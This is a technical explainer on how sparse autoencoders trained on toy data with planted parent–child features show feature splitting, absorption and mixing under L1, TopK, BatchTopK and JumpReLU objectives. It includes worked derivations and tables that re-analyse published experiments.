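# Feature splitting in toy models with planted feature hierarchies

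## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and planted features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, hoping to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is a *latent*, one hidden unit of the SAE, which might respond to text in Arabic script or to mentions of dogs. The researcher chooses how many latents the SAE has (its *width*). A narrow SAE may have a single latent for animals where a wider one has separate latents for dogs and cats. This replacement of a general latent by more specific ones is called *feature splitting*. Nobody has a list of the larger network's own concepts, so researchers can't check whether the resulting families of latents match them. They therefore also train SAEs on synthetic data in which they have planted the features themselves.

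At each layer, a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this vector as a sum of features, and the whole approach rests on that description. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. For a sentence about a dog, the sum might include an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than the vector has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. This works when only a few features are active at a time, because the overlaps between directions then seldom cause confusion.

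An SAE attempts to run the sum backwards and find the directions and strengths from the vectors alone. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE of this form, where $x$ is the activation vector:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes $f$, which holds one activation per latent. Whether a latent fires depends on how well the input matches its encoder direction, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. In the simplest case, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder then builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, to which latent $i$ contributes its activation $f_i$ times its decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder and decoder have separate parameters, so these equations allow a latent to write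 a different direction from the one it detects.

An SAE is trained to minimize the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ while keeping few latents active on any one input. The sparsity requirement is needed because an SAE usually has more latents than the vector has dimensions. Many different sets of directions then allow perfect reconstruction, so minimizing the error alone would not single out meaningful ones.

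### Three ways to impose sparsity

Bricken and colleagues used an *L1 penalty*, which adds the sum of the latent activations to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. The penalty depends on how strongly latents fire as well as on how many do, so it biases activations downwards. Suppose one latent's decoder direction has length one and points exactly along a feature of strength $m$. The best activation $f$ minimises $(m - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = m - \lambda/2$, so the latent fires too weakly by $\lambda/2$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, measures this shrinkage directly. In an L1 SAE, re-optimising only the strengths of the active latents, with the choice of active latents frozen, raised those strengths by nearly a quarter on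 average.

A second weakness of the L1 penalty is that it can be shrunk toward zero without turning any latent off. If a latent's activation is halved and its decoder vector is doubled in length, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty on that latent halves, and this can be repeated indefinitely. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that training therefore usually fixes every decoder vector at unit norm (length one). An alternative is to multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector before summing the penalty. In both versions, the L1 penalty is the sum of the lengths of the vectors that the latents add to the reconstruction.

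A *TopK* SAE does not use the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the $k$ largest activations on each input, set the rest to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone. The researcher sets *L0*, the number of active latents, directly, and no term in the loss pulls the remaining activations towards zero. In the audit's test, the average strength in a TopK SAE did not change.

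A fixed $k$ is a poor fit when some inputs contain more features than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead applies the limit to the whole batch. With $k = 2$ and a batch of 1,000 inputs, training keeps the 2,000 largest activations across the batch, so one input may keep five and another none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that after training, a single threshold estimated for the whole SAE replaces this rule, so the latents active on an input no longer depend on the other inputs in its batch.

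The remaining option is to penalise L0 itself, replacing the L1 term with $\lambda \|f\|_0$, where $\|f\|_0$ counts the non-zero activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine this with a nonlinearity called JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and passes larger values through unchanged. The SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. Because the count changes in jumps, a tiny shift in a threshold usually leaves the loss on a given input unchanged, so ordinary gradient descent has no slope to follow. But the average loss over many inputs changes smoothly, and they estimate its slope from inputs whose values fall very near the threshold.

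All of these objectives measure how accurately and sparsely an SAE reconstructs $x$, without accounting for how the larger network then uses $x$.

### One latent becomes many

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting. They trained a language model with a single transformer layer, recorded the activations of 512 of its neurons on 8 billion data points, and trained SAEs of increasing width on them. One of their examples is base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. At a width of 512, one latent appeared to fire on all base64 text. At 4,096, three latents fired on base64. One fired more on letters and another more on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode to ASCII text. At 16,384, there were many more base64 latents.

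The distinctions were meaningful. The digit latent favoured much the same next tokens as the letter latent, but gave far less weight to further digits. This is because the model's tokenizer, which splits text into units, would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so another digit token never follows a lone digit.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is some ideal set of features which an SAE of unlimited width would return. Many of these would lie in tight clusters, and a narrower SAE would return one broader latent for each cluster. Width would then work like the resolution of a microscope. (The picture was never quite a tree, since they saw latents merge as well as split on the way from one width to the next.)

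Bricken and colleagues also questioned whether the finer latents in their wider SAEs matched features in the model. These SAEs had hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and one for "the" in mathematics, which they had not expected in so small a model. The model may really have these finer features, or it may add a feature for "the" to a feature for physics, which the SAE then fuses because one active latent incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two. Bricken and colleagues allowed that this might be happening, but thought that the finer features were real at least to some extent. They argued that if the model merely added "the" to "physics", its next-word scores would be the sum of the scores for what follows "the" and for what occurs in physics, and a dedicated feature could make sharper predictions than that sum.

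The latents differ in the words they promote. A general latent for "the" in mathematical prose favours "denominator" and "theorem", and a finer one for machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier". This difference is a good argument for why a model might benefit from finer features, but much weaker evidence that this model had them. A latent whose decoder simply added a "the" direction to a "machine learning" direction would also favour "dataset" and "classifier", because in a one-layer model the effect of a sum of directions is close to the sum of their effects.

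In the extreme case, the objective alone is certainly enough to produce splits. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every vector perfectly by spreading its latents densely over the whole space, but would have no interesting structure. Somewhere between 512 latents and infinity, new latents stop reflecting features and only divide the space more finely, yet the loss keeps improving.

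The answer matters for identifying which features a model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a "punctuation" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be what drives the model's behaviour. The question is still open for real models. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a split reported in the language model GPT-2 small but found no study establishing that the split latents play distinct causal roles.

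### Planting the features

With synthetic data, researchers know the right answer in advance. Elhage and colleagues used a precursor of this method. They generated artificial features, each zero most of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1, and trained small networks to compress them into fewer dimensions, for instance five features into two dimensions. They knew the features, but the network learned the directions that represented them. In tests of SAEs, the experimenter also chooses the directions and trains only the SAE.

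An early test of this kind was Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions, and made some features more frequent than others and some pairs correlated. They were slightly surprised that an L1 SAE recovered the planted directions almost completely over a fairly wide range of penalties, even at up to about eight times the necessary width. This suggests that extra width need not cause splitting, but the random correlations did not include any strict hierarchy, in which one feature fires only when another does.

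Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, planted one. Their set-up is small enough to serve as a recipe. Choose four perpendicular directions of length one in a space of 50 dimensions. Let feature 0 fire on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%, always with strength 1. Then fix the co-occurrence. In the control condition all four fire independently; in the test condition feature 1 fires only when feature 0 does, still on 5% of inputs overall. Call feature 0 "animal" and feature 1 "dog". "Animal" is now the parent and "dog" the child, and among the inputs with an animal, one in five has a dog. To make each training input, add up the directions of whichever features are active:

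$$x = \sum_i s_i v_i, \qquad s_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the planted direction of feature $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when that feature fires. The last step is to train an SAE on these sums and compare its encoder and decoder directions with the planted ones. Chanin and colleagues used four latents and 100 million inputs.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In the control condition, the SAE had one latent per feature, and each latent's encoder and decoder both matched its feature. A table of these similarities has a 1 for each latent and its own feature and a 0 everywhere else. When the planted directions themselves overlap, the other entries are no longer all 0. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a companion post, also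 puts ten features in nine dimensions, where every pair of features has a similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude even before an SAE is trained.

The following table gives values calculated by hand for two latents that together perfectly reconstruct both "animal" alone and "animal" with "dog".

| | "animal" direction | "dog" direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1, encoder | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Latent 1, decoder | 1.00 | 0.00 |
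| Latent 2, encoder | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent 2, decoder | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The encoder rows show when a latent fires, and the decoder rows show what it writes. Latent 1 writes only "animal". Its encoder responds to "animal" and is inhibited equally strongly by "dog", so when an input contains both, the two cancel and the latent doesn't fire. Latent 2 fires exactly when there is a dog, and it writes "animal" and "dog" in equal parts. Judged by its decoder alone, latent 1 would look like a perfect animal detector, even though it doesn't fire on dogs.

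A single average can hide this kind of fault. Conjecture scored recovery by finding the decoder direction most similar to each planted feature and averaging those cosine similarities. The latents in the table would score about 0.85, even though the animal latent misses every dog. The score also ignores any latent that is not the best match for any planted feature, so an SAE with all the right latents and many needless splits could still get a perfect score. Cosine similarities also leave out the biases that help determine whether a latent fires, so the companion post lists how each latent responds to sample inputs as well.

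An SAE's latents can differ from the planted features in four named ways. In *feature splitting*, latents for particular animals, such as dogs and cats, replace the "animal" latent. In *feature absorption*, the pattern in the table, the SAE still has an "animal" latent, but it doesn't activate on dogs, and the "dog" latent's output includes the "animal" direction as well as its own. A *composed latent* represents a combination, such as "brown dog", of features that the experimenter planted separately. In *feature hedging*, the SAE has too few latents to represent "animal" and "dog" separately, and its "animal" latent includes part of the "dog" direction.

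Chanin and colleagues regard an ordinary split as fairly harmless, because the pieces are still easy to identify. Absorption is worse for anyone who relies on the "animal" latent, because that latent then fails on dogs without warning. In their test condition, the L1 penalty produced absorption even with a latent available for every feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that hedging looks different from absorption in a similarity table. Hedging adds a "dog" component with the same sign to both the encoder and the decoder of the "animal" latent, whereas absorption adds a negative "dog" component to the encoder and none to the decoder.

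## A parent and a child feature under an L1 penalty

Chanin and colleagues trained two SAEs on data with four features, using a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and an L1 coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for both. The SAEs differed only in their training data. In one dataset all four features fire independently, and in the other "dog" fires only when "animal" does.

By the shrinkage formula $\lambda/2$, that coefficient lowers an activation of 1 by only 0.000015, so the penalty has almost no effect on how accurately the SAE reconstructs its inputs. It acts as a tie-breaker when two sets of weights reconstruct the data equally well, because the set with the smaller total activation has the lower loss.

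When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. With the hierarchy, the animal and dog latents showed absorption, but the latents for the two unrelated features still matched their features perfectly.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that in this run, the animal latent fires at 0.99 when only the animal feature is present. When the animal and dog features are both present, the animal latent does not fire and the dog latent fires at 1.42, so the SAE uses one latent for both planted features.

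### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption reduces the loss in this setting. They use a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 to describe how much of the "animal" direction the dog latent has taken over. Write $v_0$ for the "animal" direction and $v_1$ for "dog". The weights are then:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent | $v_0 - \delta v_1$ | $v_0$ |
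| Dog latent | $v_1$ | $v_1 + \delta v_0$ |

At $\delta = 0$ these are the two planted features. At $\delta = 1$ they are the fully absorbed pair.

On an animal alone, the animal latent fires at 1 and the dog latent at 0, and the output is $v_0$, as it should be. On an animal with a dog, the negative part of the animal latent's encoder reduces its activation to $1 - \delta$, while the dog latent fires at 1. The output is

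$$(1 - \delta)\,v_0 + (v_1 + \delta v_0) = v_0 + v_1 .$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, so reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The L1 cost does depend on $\delta$. It is 1 on an animal alone and $(1 - \delta) + 1$ on an animal with a dog. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of an animal alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both together, the expected cost is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10} .$$

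In the experiment, "animal" fires on 25% of inputs and "dog" on 5%, so $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20. The L1 penalty therefore falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, and absorption adds no reconstruction error.

The hierarchy matters because it rules out inputs that contain "dog" without "animal". On such an input, these latents would output $v_1 + \delta v_0$, which includes an "animal" component that the input lacks. These inputs make up 3.75% of the data in the independent condition. A fully absorbed pair would have a squared error of at least 0.5 on each of them, and at this L1 coefficient the reduction in activation would offset less than a ten-thousandth of that error. With the hierarchy, this error disappears and only the reduction in activation remains.

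### Correcting for decoder length

In the proof, the length of the dog latent's decoder grows from 1 to about 1.414 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, which the usual unit-norm constraint would not allow. Some of the reduction in loss could therefore come from the longer decoder rather than absorption.

To check, divide the dog latent's decoder by its length, $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, and multiply its activation by the same amount. The output doesn't change, but the cost of an animal with a dog becomes

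$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2} .$$

Chanin and colleagues do not make this correction. The unit-length figures below are calculated by hand from the formula.

| $\delta$ | Cost of a joint firing, as in the proof | Cost of a joint firing, unit-length decoders | Expected cost, as in the proof | Expected cost, unit-length decoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 1.500 | 1.618 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
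| 1 | 1.000 | 1.414 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The conclusion still holds, but the reduction in the expected penalty shrinks from about 17% to about 10%. The penalty still decreases all the way to $\delta = 1$, though more slowly towards the end.

With unit-length decoders, the L1 penalty is the total length of the vectors that the latents add together. Separate latents reconstruct $v_0 + v_1$ by adding one unit along "animal" and one unit along "dog", for a total length of 2. The absorbed dog latent reconstructs the same sum with a single vector along the diagonal, which has length $\sqrt{2}$.

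The trained SAE fits the corrected version. Its dog latent fired at 1.42 on a joint input. It should fire at 1.414 with unit-length decoders, but would fire at 1.00 with the weights in the proof.

Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the alternative penalty, which weights activations by decoder length, has the same optimal solutions as the unit-length version, up to rescaling. The figure of 0.271 therefore applies to both.

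### Could another solution be better?

The proof compares only the solutions that $\delta$ describes. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they assume that the SAE learns, or is constrained to, weights of this form. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* gives another form, in which the absorbing latent's encoder is $v_0 + v_1$ with a bias of −1. When only "animal" is present, this latent computes $1 - 1 = 0$ and does not fire. When "animal" and "dog" are both present, it computes $2 - 1 = 1$ and fires. It behaves exactly like the fully absorbed dog latent on the data, although its encoder responds to "animal" and that latent's encoder does not.

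Still, the $\delta$ family is enough to rule out the solution a researcher would want, in which the SAE learns the two planted features. A small amount of absorption always lowers the L1 penalty of that solution without reducing accuracy, so the solution is not even a local minimum (a point that no small change improves).

Dorrell reaches the same result with a different argument, which holds for any angle between the two directions except perfect alignment. He derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy. For two latents, the relevant condition uses the second latent's activation divided by its mean, minus 1. This quantity is −1 when the second latent is off and positive when it fires more strongly than average. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values this quantity takes on inputs where the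 first latent is off.

For example, a faithful dog latent that fires at 1 on 5% of inputs has a mean of 0.05, so the value is −1 without a dog and $1/0.05 - 1 = 19$ with one. If the features are independent, dogs sometimes appear when "animal" is off, so the value still ranges from −1 to 19 when "animal" is off, which allows any angle. If "dog" requires "animal", no input without an animal contains a dog. The value on those inputs is always −1, so $\cos\theta$ must be 1 and the two directions must be identical, which rules out perpendicular directions. Absorption turns the animal latent off whenever there is a dog, so the range is −1 to 19 again and perpendicular directions are allowed.

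These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they can rule out the faithful pair but can't show that absorption is best. Another of Dorrell's results helps show that. When reconstruction is close to perfect, the best decoder bias is the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs. A dictionary can reach the lowest possible loss once it has one latent for each ray from this point through the data.

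With only "animal" and "dog" in the data, 75% of inputs contain neither feature, so the geometric median is zero. The remaining inputs lie on two rays, one towards $v_0$ and one towards $v_0 + v_1$. The two latents of the fully absorbed pair cover both rays. No wider SAE could do better, so absorption here does not result from having too few latents. This argument does not extend to all four features, because the two independent ones sometimes fire alongside "animal", "dog" or each other, which creates more rays than the SAE has latents.

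Dorrell's analysis also lets the activations take the best values for each input, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a single encoder layer. This difference can matter in general, but it doesn't for this pair, because a simple encoder already produces the absorbed activations.

Some evidence suggests that the same condition holds in SAEs trained on language models. Dorrell tested a standard SAE from the middle of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents. Violations did appear when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on code, which differ from its training text, so the test can detect them. These violations tended to be hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for instance, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for "as" or "like" fired.

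This makes it hard to learn much from the absence of strict parent–child pairs among an L1 SAE's latents, since such pairs would be missing whether or not the language model represented its concepts in a hierarchy.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest another way for absorption to arise. They analyse reconstruction error without an L1 term and argue that hierarchies lead to absorption as a *partial minimum*, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the error, although changing both might. An SAE could then get stuck in an absorbed solution even when a better one exists. But their simplified loss weights each feature by how often it fires alone, and "dog" never fires alone, so their result supports the planted case indirectly at best.

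### When the parent's strength varies

So far every feature has fired at exactly 1, which Chanin and colleagues consider unrealistic. In their next experiment, the strength of "animal" varies from input to input while "dog" stays at 1. The directions show the familiar absorption pattern. The activations are less tidy:

| "animal" strength | "dog" strength | Animal latent | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|
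| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this *partial absorption*. The dog latent has absorbed most of the "animal" direction, but the animal latent often still fires weakly when both features are present. They argue that a single latent writes "animal" and "dog" in a fixed ratio, so it can't adjust when only one of them changes in strength, and the animal latent makes up the difference.

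The unit-length formula fits these numbers closely. With $\delta = 0.78$, the dog latent should fire at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$ and contribute 0.78 of "animal". The animal latent then has to add 0.22 when the true strength of "animal" is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the dog latent already contributes slightly too much, and the animal latent stays off because it can't fire negatively. The combined activation on a full-strength joint input is 1.49, well below the 2 that separate latents would need.

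How often the animal latent goes silent depends on the spread of the "animal" strength, which the two write-ups report differently. The paper gives a *variance* of 0.1, while *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives a *standard deviation* of 0.1. If the strengths are normally distributed around 1, they fall below 0.78 on about one joint input in 70 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and on about one in four with a variance of 0.1.

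The post's own run also has somewhat different activations. The animal latent fires at 1.14 on an animal alone. On a full-strength joint input, the animal latent fires at 0.20 and the dog latent at 1.37. An activation of 1.14 is too high for a unit-length decoder reconstructing a feature of strength 1, so the decoders in that run were probably slightly shorter than unit length. The behaviour is otherwise the same, with the animal latent falling to 0.10 at a strength of 0.90 and to zero at 0.75.

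Partial absorption makes the animal latent an unreliable detector. The latent fires on a dog only when the "animal" feature is stronger than the amount the dog latent already supplies. A detection cutoff of 0.3, for example, would miss every dog in the paper's table, including those on which the latent does fire.

### When the child sometimes fires alone

Strict hierarchies may be rarer than loose ones, so another variant lets "dog" fire without "animal" 5% of the time. (The word "dog" in "hot dog" would be an example.) *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives activations for two L1 coefficients:

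| Input | Animal latent, coefficient 0.005 | Dog latent, coefficient 0.005 | Animal latent, coefficient 0.02 | Dog latent, coefficient 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| both | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| "dog" alone | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

At the lower L1 coefficient, absorption is partial. Both latents fire when they should, but the animal latent fires more weakly when a dog is present. At the higher coefficient, the animal latent doesn't fire on dogs. A similar run in the paper looks like the partial case, with latent activations of 0.67 and 1.05 when both features are present.

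Each time "dog" fires alone, the absorbing latent adds some "animal" that isn't there, which raises the reconstruction error. The penalty therefore no longer just breaks ties between solutions that reconstruct equally well. Absorption reduces the L1 term, and a larger coefficient lets that reduction offset more error. The main experiment's coefficient was enough for full absorption when the hierarchy had no exceptions, and even the lower coefficient here is more than 150 times as large.

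That contrast weakens the post's broader claim that absorption will occur whenever features co-occur. The post's examples include "dogs are animals" and "the sky is blue". The first is a strict hierarchy, at least in principle, but the sky can be grey, so the amount of absorption in the second should depend on how common the exceptions are and how strong the penalty is. Independent features also co-occur by chance, and the main experiment recovered those perfectly.

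At the higher coefficient, the dog latent's encoder had picked up some of the "animal" direction, which doesn't happen in the strict hierarchy and which puzzled the post's author. A likely explanation is that this improves reconstruction. The fully absorbed dog latent writes along the diagonal between "animal" and "dog". It should fire at about 1.41 to reconstruct both features, and at about 0.71 to get as close as possible to "dog" alone. An encoder that responds only to "dog" would give the same activation in both cases, but one that also responds to "animal" can give different activations. The observed values were 1.40 and 0.70, very close to the ideal ones.

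The latent reconstructs "dog" alone poorly, even at its ideal activation of 0.70. The reconstruction contains about half a unit each of "dog" and "animal", so both features appear moderately active even though the input contains no "animal".

### Ten features in nine dimensions

Perpendicular directions simplify calculation, but features in superposition overlap, so the post repeats the strict hierarchy with ten features in nine dimensions. "Animal" again fires on 25% of inputs and the other nine features on 5% each, all at strength 1. The L1 coefficient is 0.03, a thousand times higher than in the main experiment, because the extra features in superposition seemed to require it.

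Absorption appears again. The animal latent's encoder responds less to dogs, and the dog latent's decoder mixes the animal and dog directions. The post reports similarities between directions but no activations, so it isn't clear whether the animal latent stops firing on dogs or only fires more weakly.

The animal latent's encoder also suppresses interference from the eight unrelated features unusually strongly. The post suggests that this sharpens the absorption. It might equally be a normal effect of superposition, where any latent must filter out features whose directions partly overlap with its own. A run with the same ten features firing independently would help separate the two explanations, but the post doesn't include one.

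Tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption both here and in the four-feature model. Chanin and colleagues still found the same absorption pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which replaces the L1 penalty so that the lengths of the vectors no longer add to the loss.

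## The same hierarchy under TopK and L0 objectives

Absorption still pays in a BatchTopK SAE because it frees a slot, one of the limited number of activations that the SAE can keep. Take an input in which "animal" and "dog" are both active at strength 1, and compare separate latents for the two planted features with the fully absorbed pair:

| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
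| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, unit-length decoders | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Squared error with two slots | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with one slot | 1 | 0 |

When TopK leaves only one slot for an input containing both "animal" and "dog", separate latents can represent only one of them, and the missing unit vector gives a squared error of 1. An absorbed dog latent avoids this error by writing both directions. If the objective penalises L0 instead of fixing it, absorption removes one active latent on each of these inputs, which lowers the loss by $\lambda$. In the four-feature data from the L1 experiments, the average number of active animal and dog latents would fall from 0.30 to 0.25.

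*Priors in Time* (2025) derives that an L0 penalty assumes all combinations of a given number of active latents are equally likely. But in a strict hierarchy, "dog" implies "animal", so an efficient description needs only "dog". The L0 penalty still counts both latents, and absorption reduces the count to one.

### Partial absorption

The objectives differ more when absorption is incomplete. As before, $\delta$ is the share of the "animal" direction that the dog latent has taken over. These values are calculated by hand for one input with both features, using unit-length decoders:

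| $\delta$ | L1 penalty | Active latents | Squared error with one slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

The L1 penalty falls with every step from the planted features towards absorption, but the L0 count stays at 2 until the animal latent is completely off.

A TopK SAE with $k=1$ behaves more like the L1 case. When $\delta > 0$, the dog latent fires more strongly than the animal latent, so TopK keeps only the dog latent. The error is then $(1-\delta)^2$, which shrinks as absorption increases.

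With JumpReLU, the threshold can switch the animal latent off before $\delta$ reaches 1. This removes a penalty of $\lambda$ and adds an error of $(1-\delta)^2$, so it lowers the loss once $\delta$ exceeds $1 - \sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 0.8 for $\lambda = 0.04$. Once the latent is off, minimizing the reconstruction error raises $\delta$ to 1.

Variation in the strength of "animal" also has a different effect under L0. In the L1 experiments, the animal latent fired weakly to correct the dog latent's output. L0 penalizes a weak correction as much as a full activation. Without the correction, a single latent along the diagonal leaves an average squared error of about 0.05 when the variance is 0.1, so full absorption lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is larger than about 0.05.

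### Twelve features and two slots

Chanin and colleagues used a larger toy model to test a BatchTopK SAE, because a TopK SAE doesn't learn the correct features if $k$ is too large for its width. They planted 12 perpendicular features, all with strength 1. The parent fires on 40% of inputs, and the child fires on 60% of the inputs that contain the parent. The other ten features fire independently, each on 15% of inputs.

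The text gives $k = 2$, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives $k = 12$. The caption is probably a slip, since a limit of 12 would have almost no effect on data with about two active features per input. (The text also says that the child fires only when the child itself fires, where it must mean the parent.)

The SAE's encoder and decoder directions showed clear absorption. Chanin and colleagues explain that absorption improves reconstruction at a given $k$, and a calculation of the available slots supports this. The average number of active planted features is

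$$0.40 + 0.40 \times 0.60 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14 .$$

This exceeds the two available slots. Full absorption turns off the parent's latent on the 24% of inputs that contain both parent and child, which lowers the requirement to 1.90.

In a batch of 1,000 inputs, separate latents would need about 2,140 activations, but the SAE can keep only 2,000. The 140 missing activations would each add a squared error of 1, for an average of 0.14 per input. The absorbed pair needs only about 1,900 activations, so the SAE can keep them all.

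The experiment therefore shows that absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty, but it tests only an SAE with too few slots. A run with $k = 3$ would have been a useful comparison.

### When there are enough slots

When $k$ is comfortably above 2.14, separate and absorbed latents can both reconstruct the 12-feature data perfectly. The TopK objective has no other term that distinguishes them, so they have the same loss, as does every partly absorbed pair. Which solution training reaches then depends on where it starts and how it proceeds.

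Varying the parent's strength would partly break this tie. As in the L1 experiments, the parent's latent can't subtract from what the child's latent writes, so full absorption leaves an error when the parent is weaker than usual. At $\delta = 0.5$, there is no error as long as the parent's strength stays above 0.5. Variation would therefore discourage full absorption, but the planted features still wouldn't be the only solution with the lowest loss.

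Existing theory doesn't settle what training would do here. Dorrell analyses only the L1 penalty. Tang and colleagues suggest that an SAE could get stuck in an absorbed solution without any penalty, but their definition of a hierarchy requires some child to be active whenever the parent is. The 12-feature data doesn't meet this condition, because the parent fires alone on 16% of inputs.

The most direct evidence on the choice of $k$ comes from an experiment with features that are correlated but not strictly hierarchical. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature fires on 40% of inputs, so the *true L0*, the average number of planted features active per input, is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

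An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another, with an L0 of 1.8 (a batch-wide limit allows fractions), started at the correct solution, so that any errors would come from the training objective and not from a bad starting point, but it moved away from that solution. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0, but no component of one another's features. When the correlation was negative, they acquired a negative component of feature 0, and when it was zero, there was no mixing. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the planted features.

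We can't infer from the good result at an L0 of 2 what would happen with a strict hierarchy. If the correlation of 0.4 applies to whether the features fire, then feature 0 is missing from 36% of the inputs that contain feature 1. A latent that always reconstructed both features would be wrong on those inputs, so separate latents give a lower loss once enough latents can be active. In a strict hierarchy, feature 0 is present whenever feature 1 is, so this error would not occur.

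A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing rates that decrease from 34.5% to 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give its true L0 as 11, although evenly spaced rates between those values would add up to about 9.9. They compared three settings:

| SAE's L0 | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent is affected by mixing, especially those for frequent features |
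| 11 | The SAE recovers the planted features |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are still correct |

Many different sets of latents can reconstruct the data well when L0 is too high, so it makes sense that some latents end up wrong. When L0 is too low, the objective favours the wrong latents because they give a lower reconstruction error than the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features.

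This is a problem for the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and favor the SAE with the lower curve. On such a plot, an SAE with all the right features would look worse than one that mixes them.

Starting with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. The SAE still learned the correct features when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training, but many latents remained wrong when L0 was raised from 2 to 11.

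### Why a shortage of slots causes mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct solution isn't a local minimum when some active features don't get a slot. The proof covers a tied TopK SAE with no biases and perpendicular features. Suppose latent $i$ fires on an input where feature $j$ is also active but feature $j$'s latent has no slot. Tilting latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error on that input by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. On other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt lowers the overall error.

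The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. Strengths are never negative, so the formula predicts positive mixing even for independent or negatively correlated features. The trained SAEs instead showed no mixing for independent features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. A likely reason is that the proof leaves out the decoder bias, which can supply the average contribution of the missing features. The latents then account for deviations from that average, and the direction of those deviations depends on the correlation.

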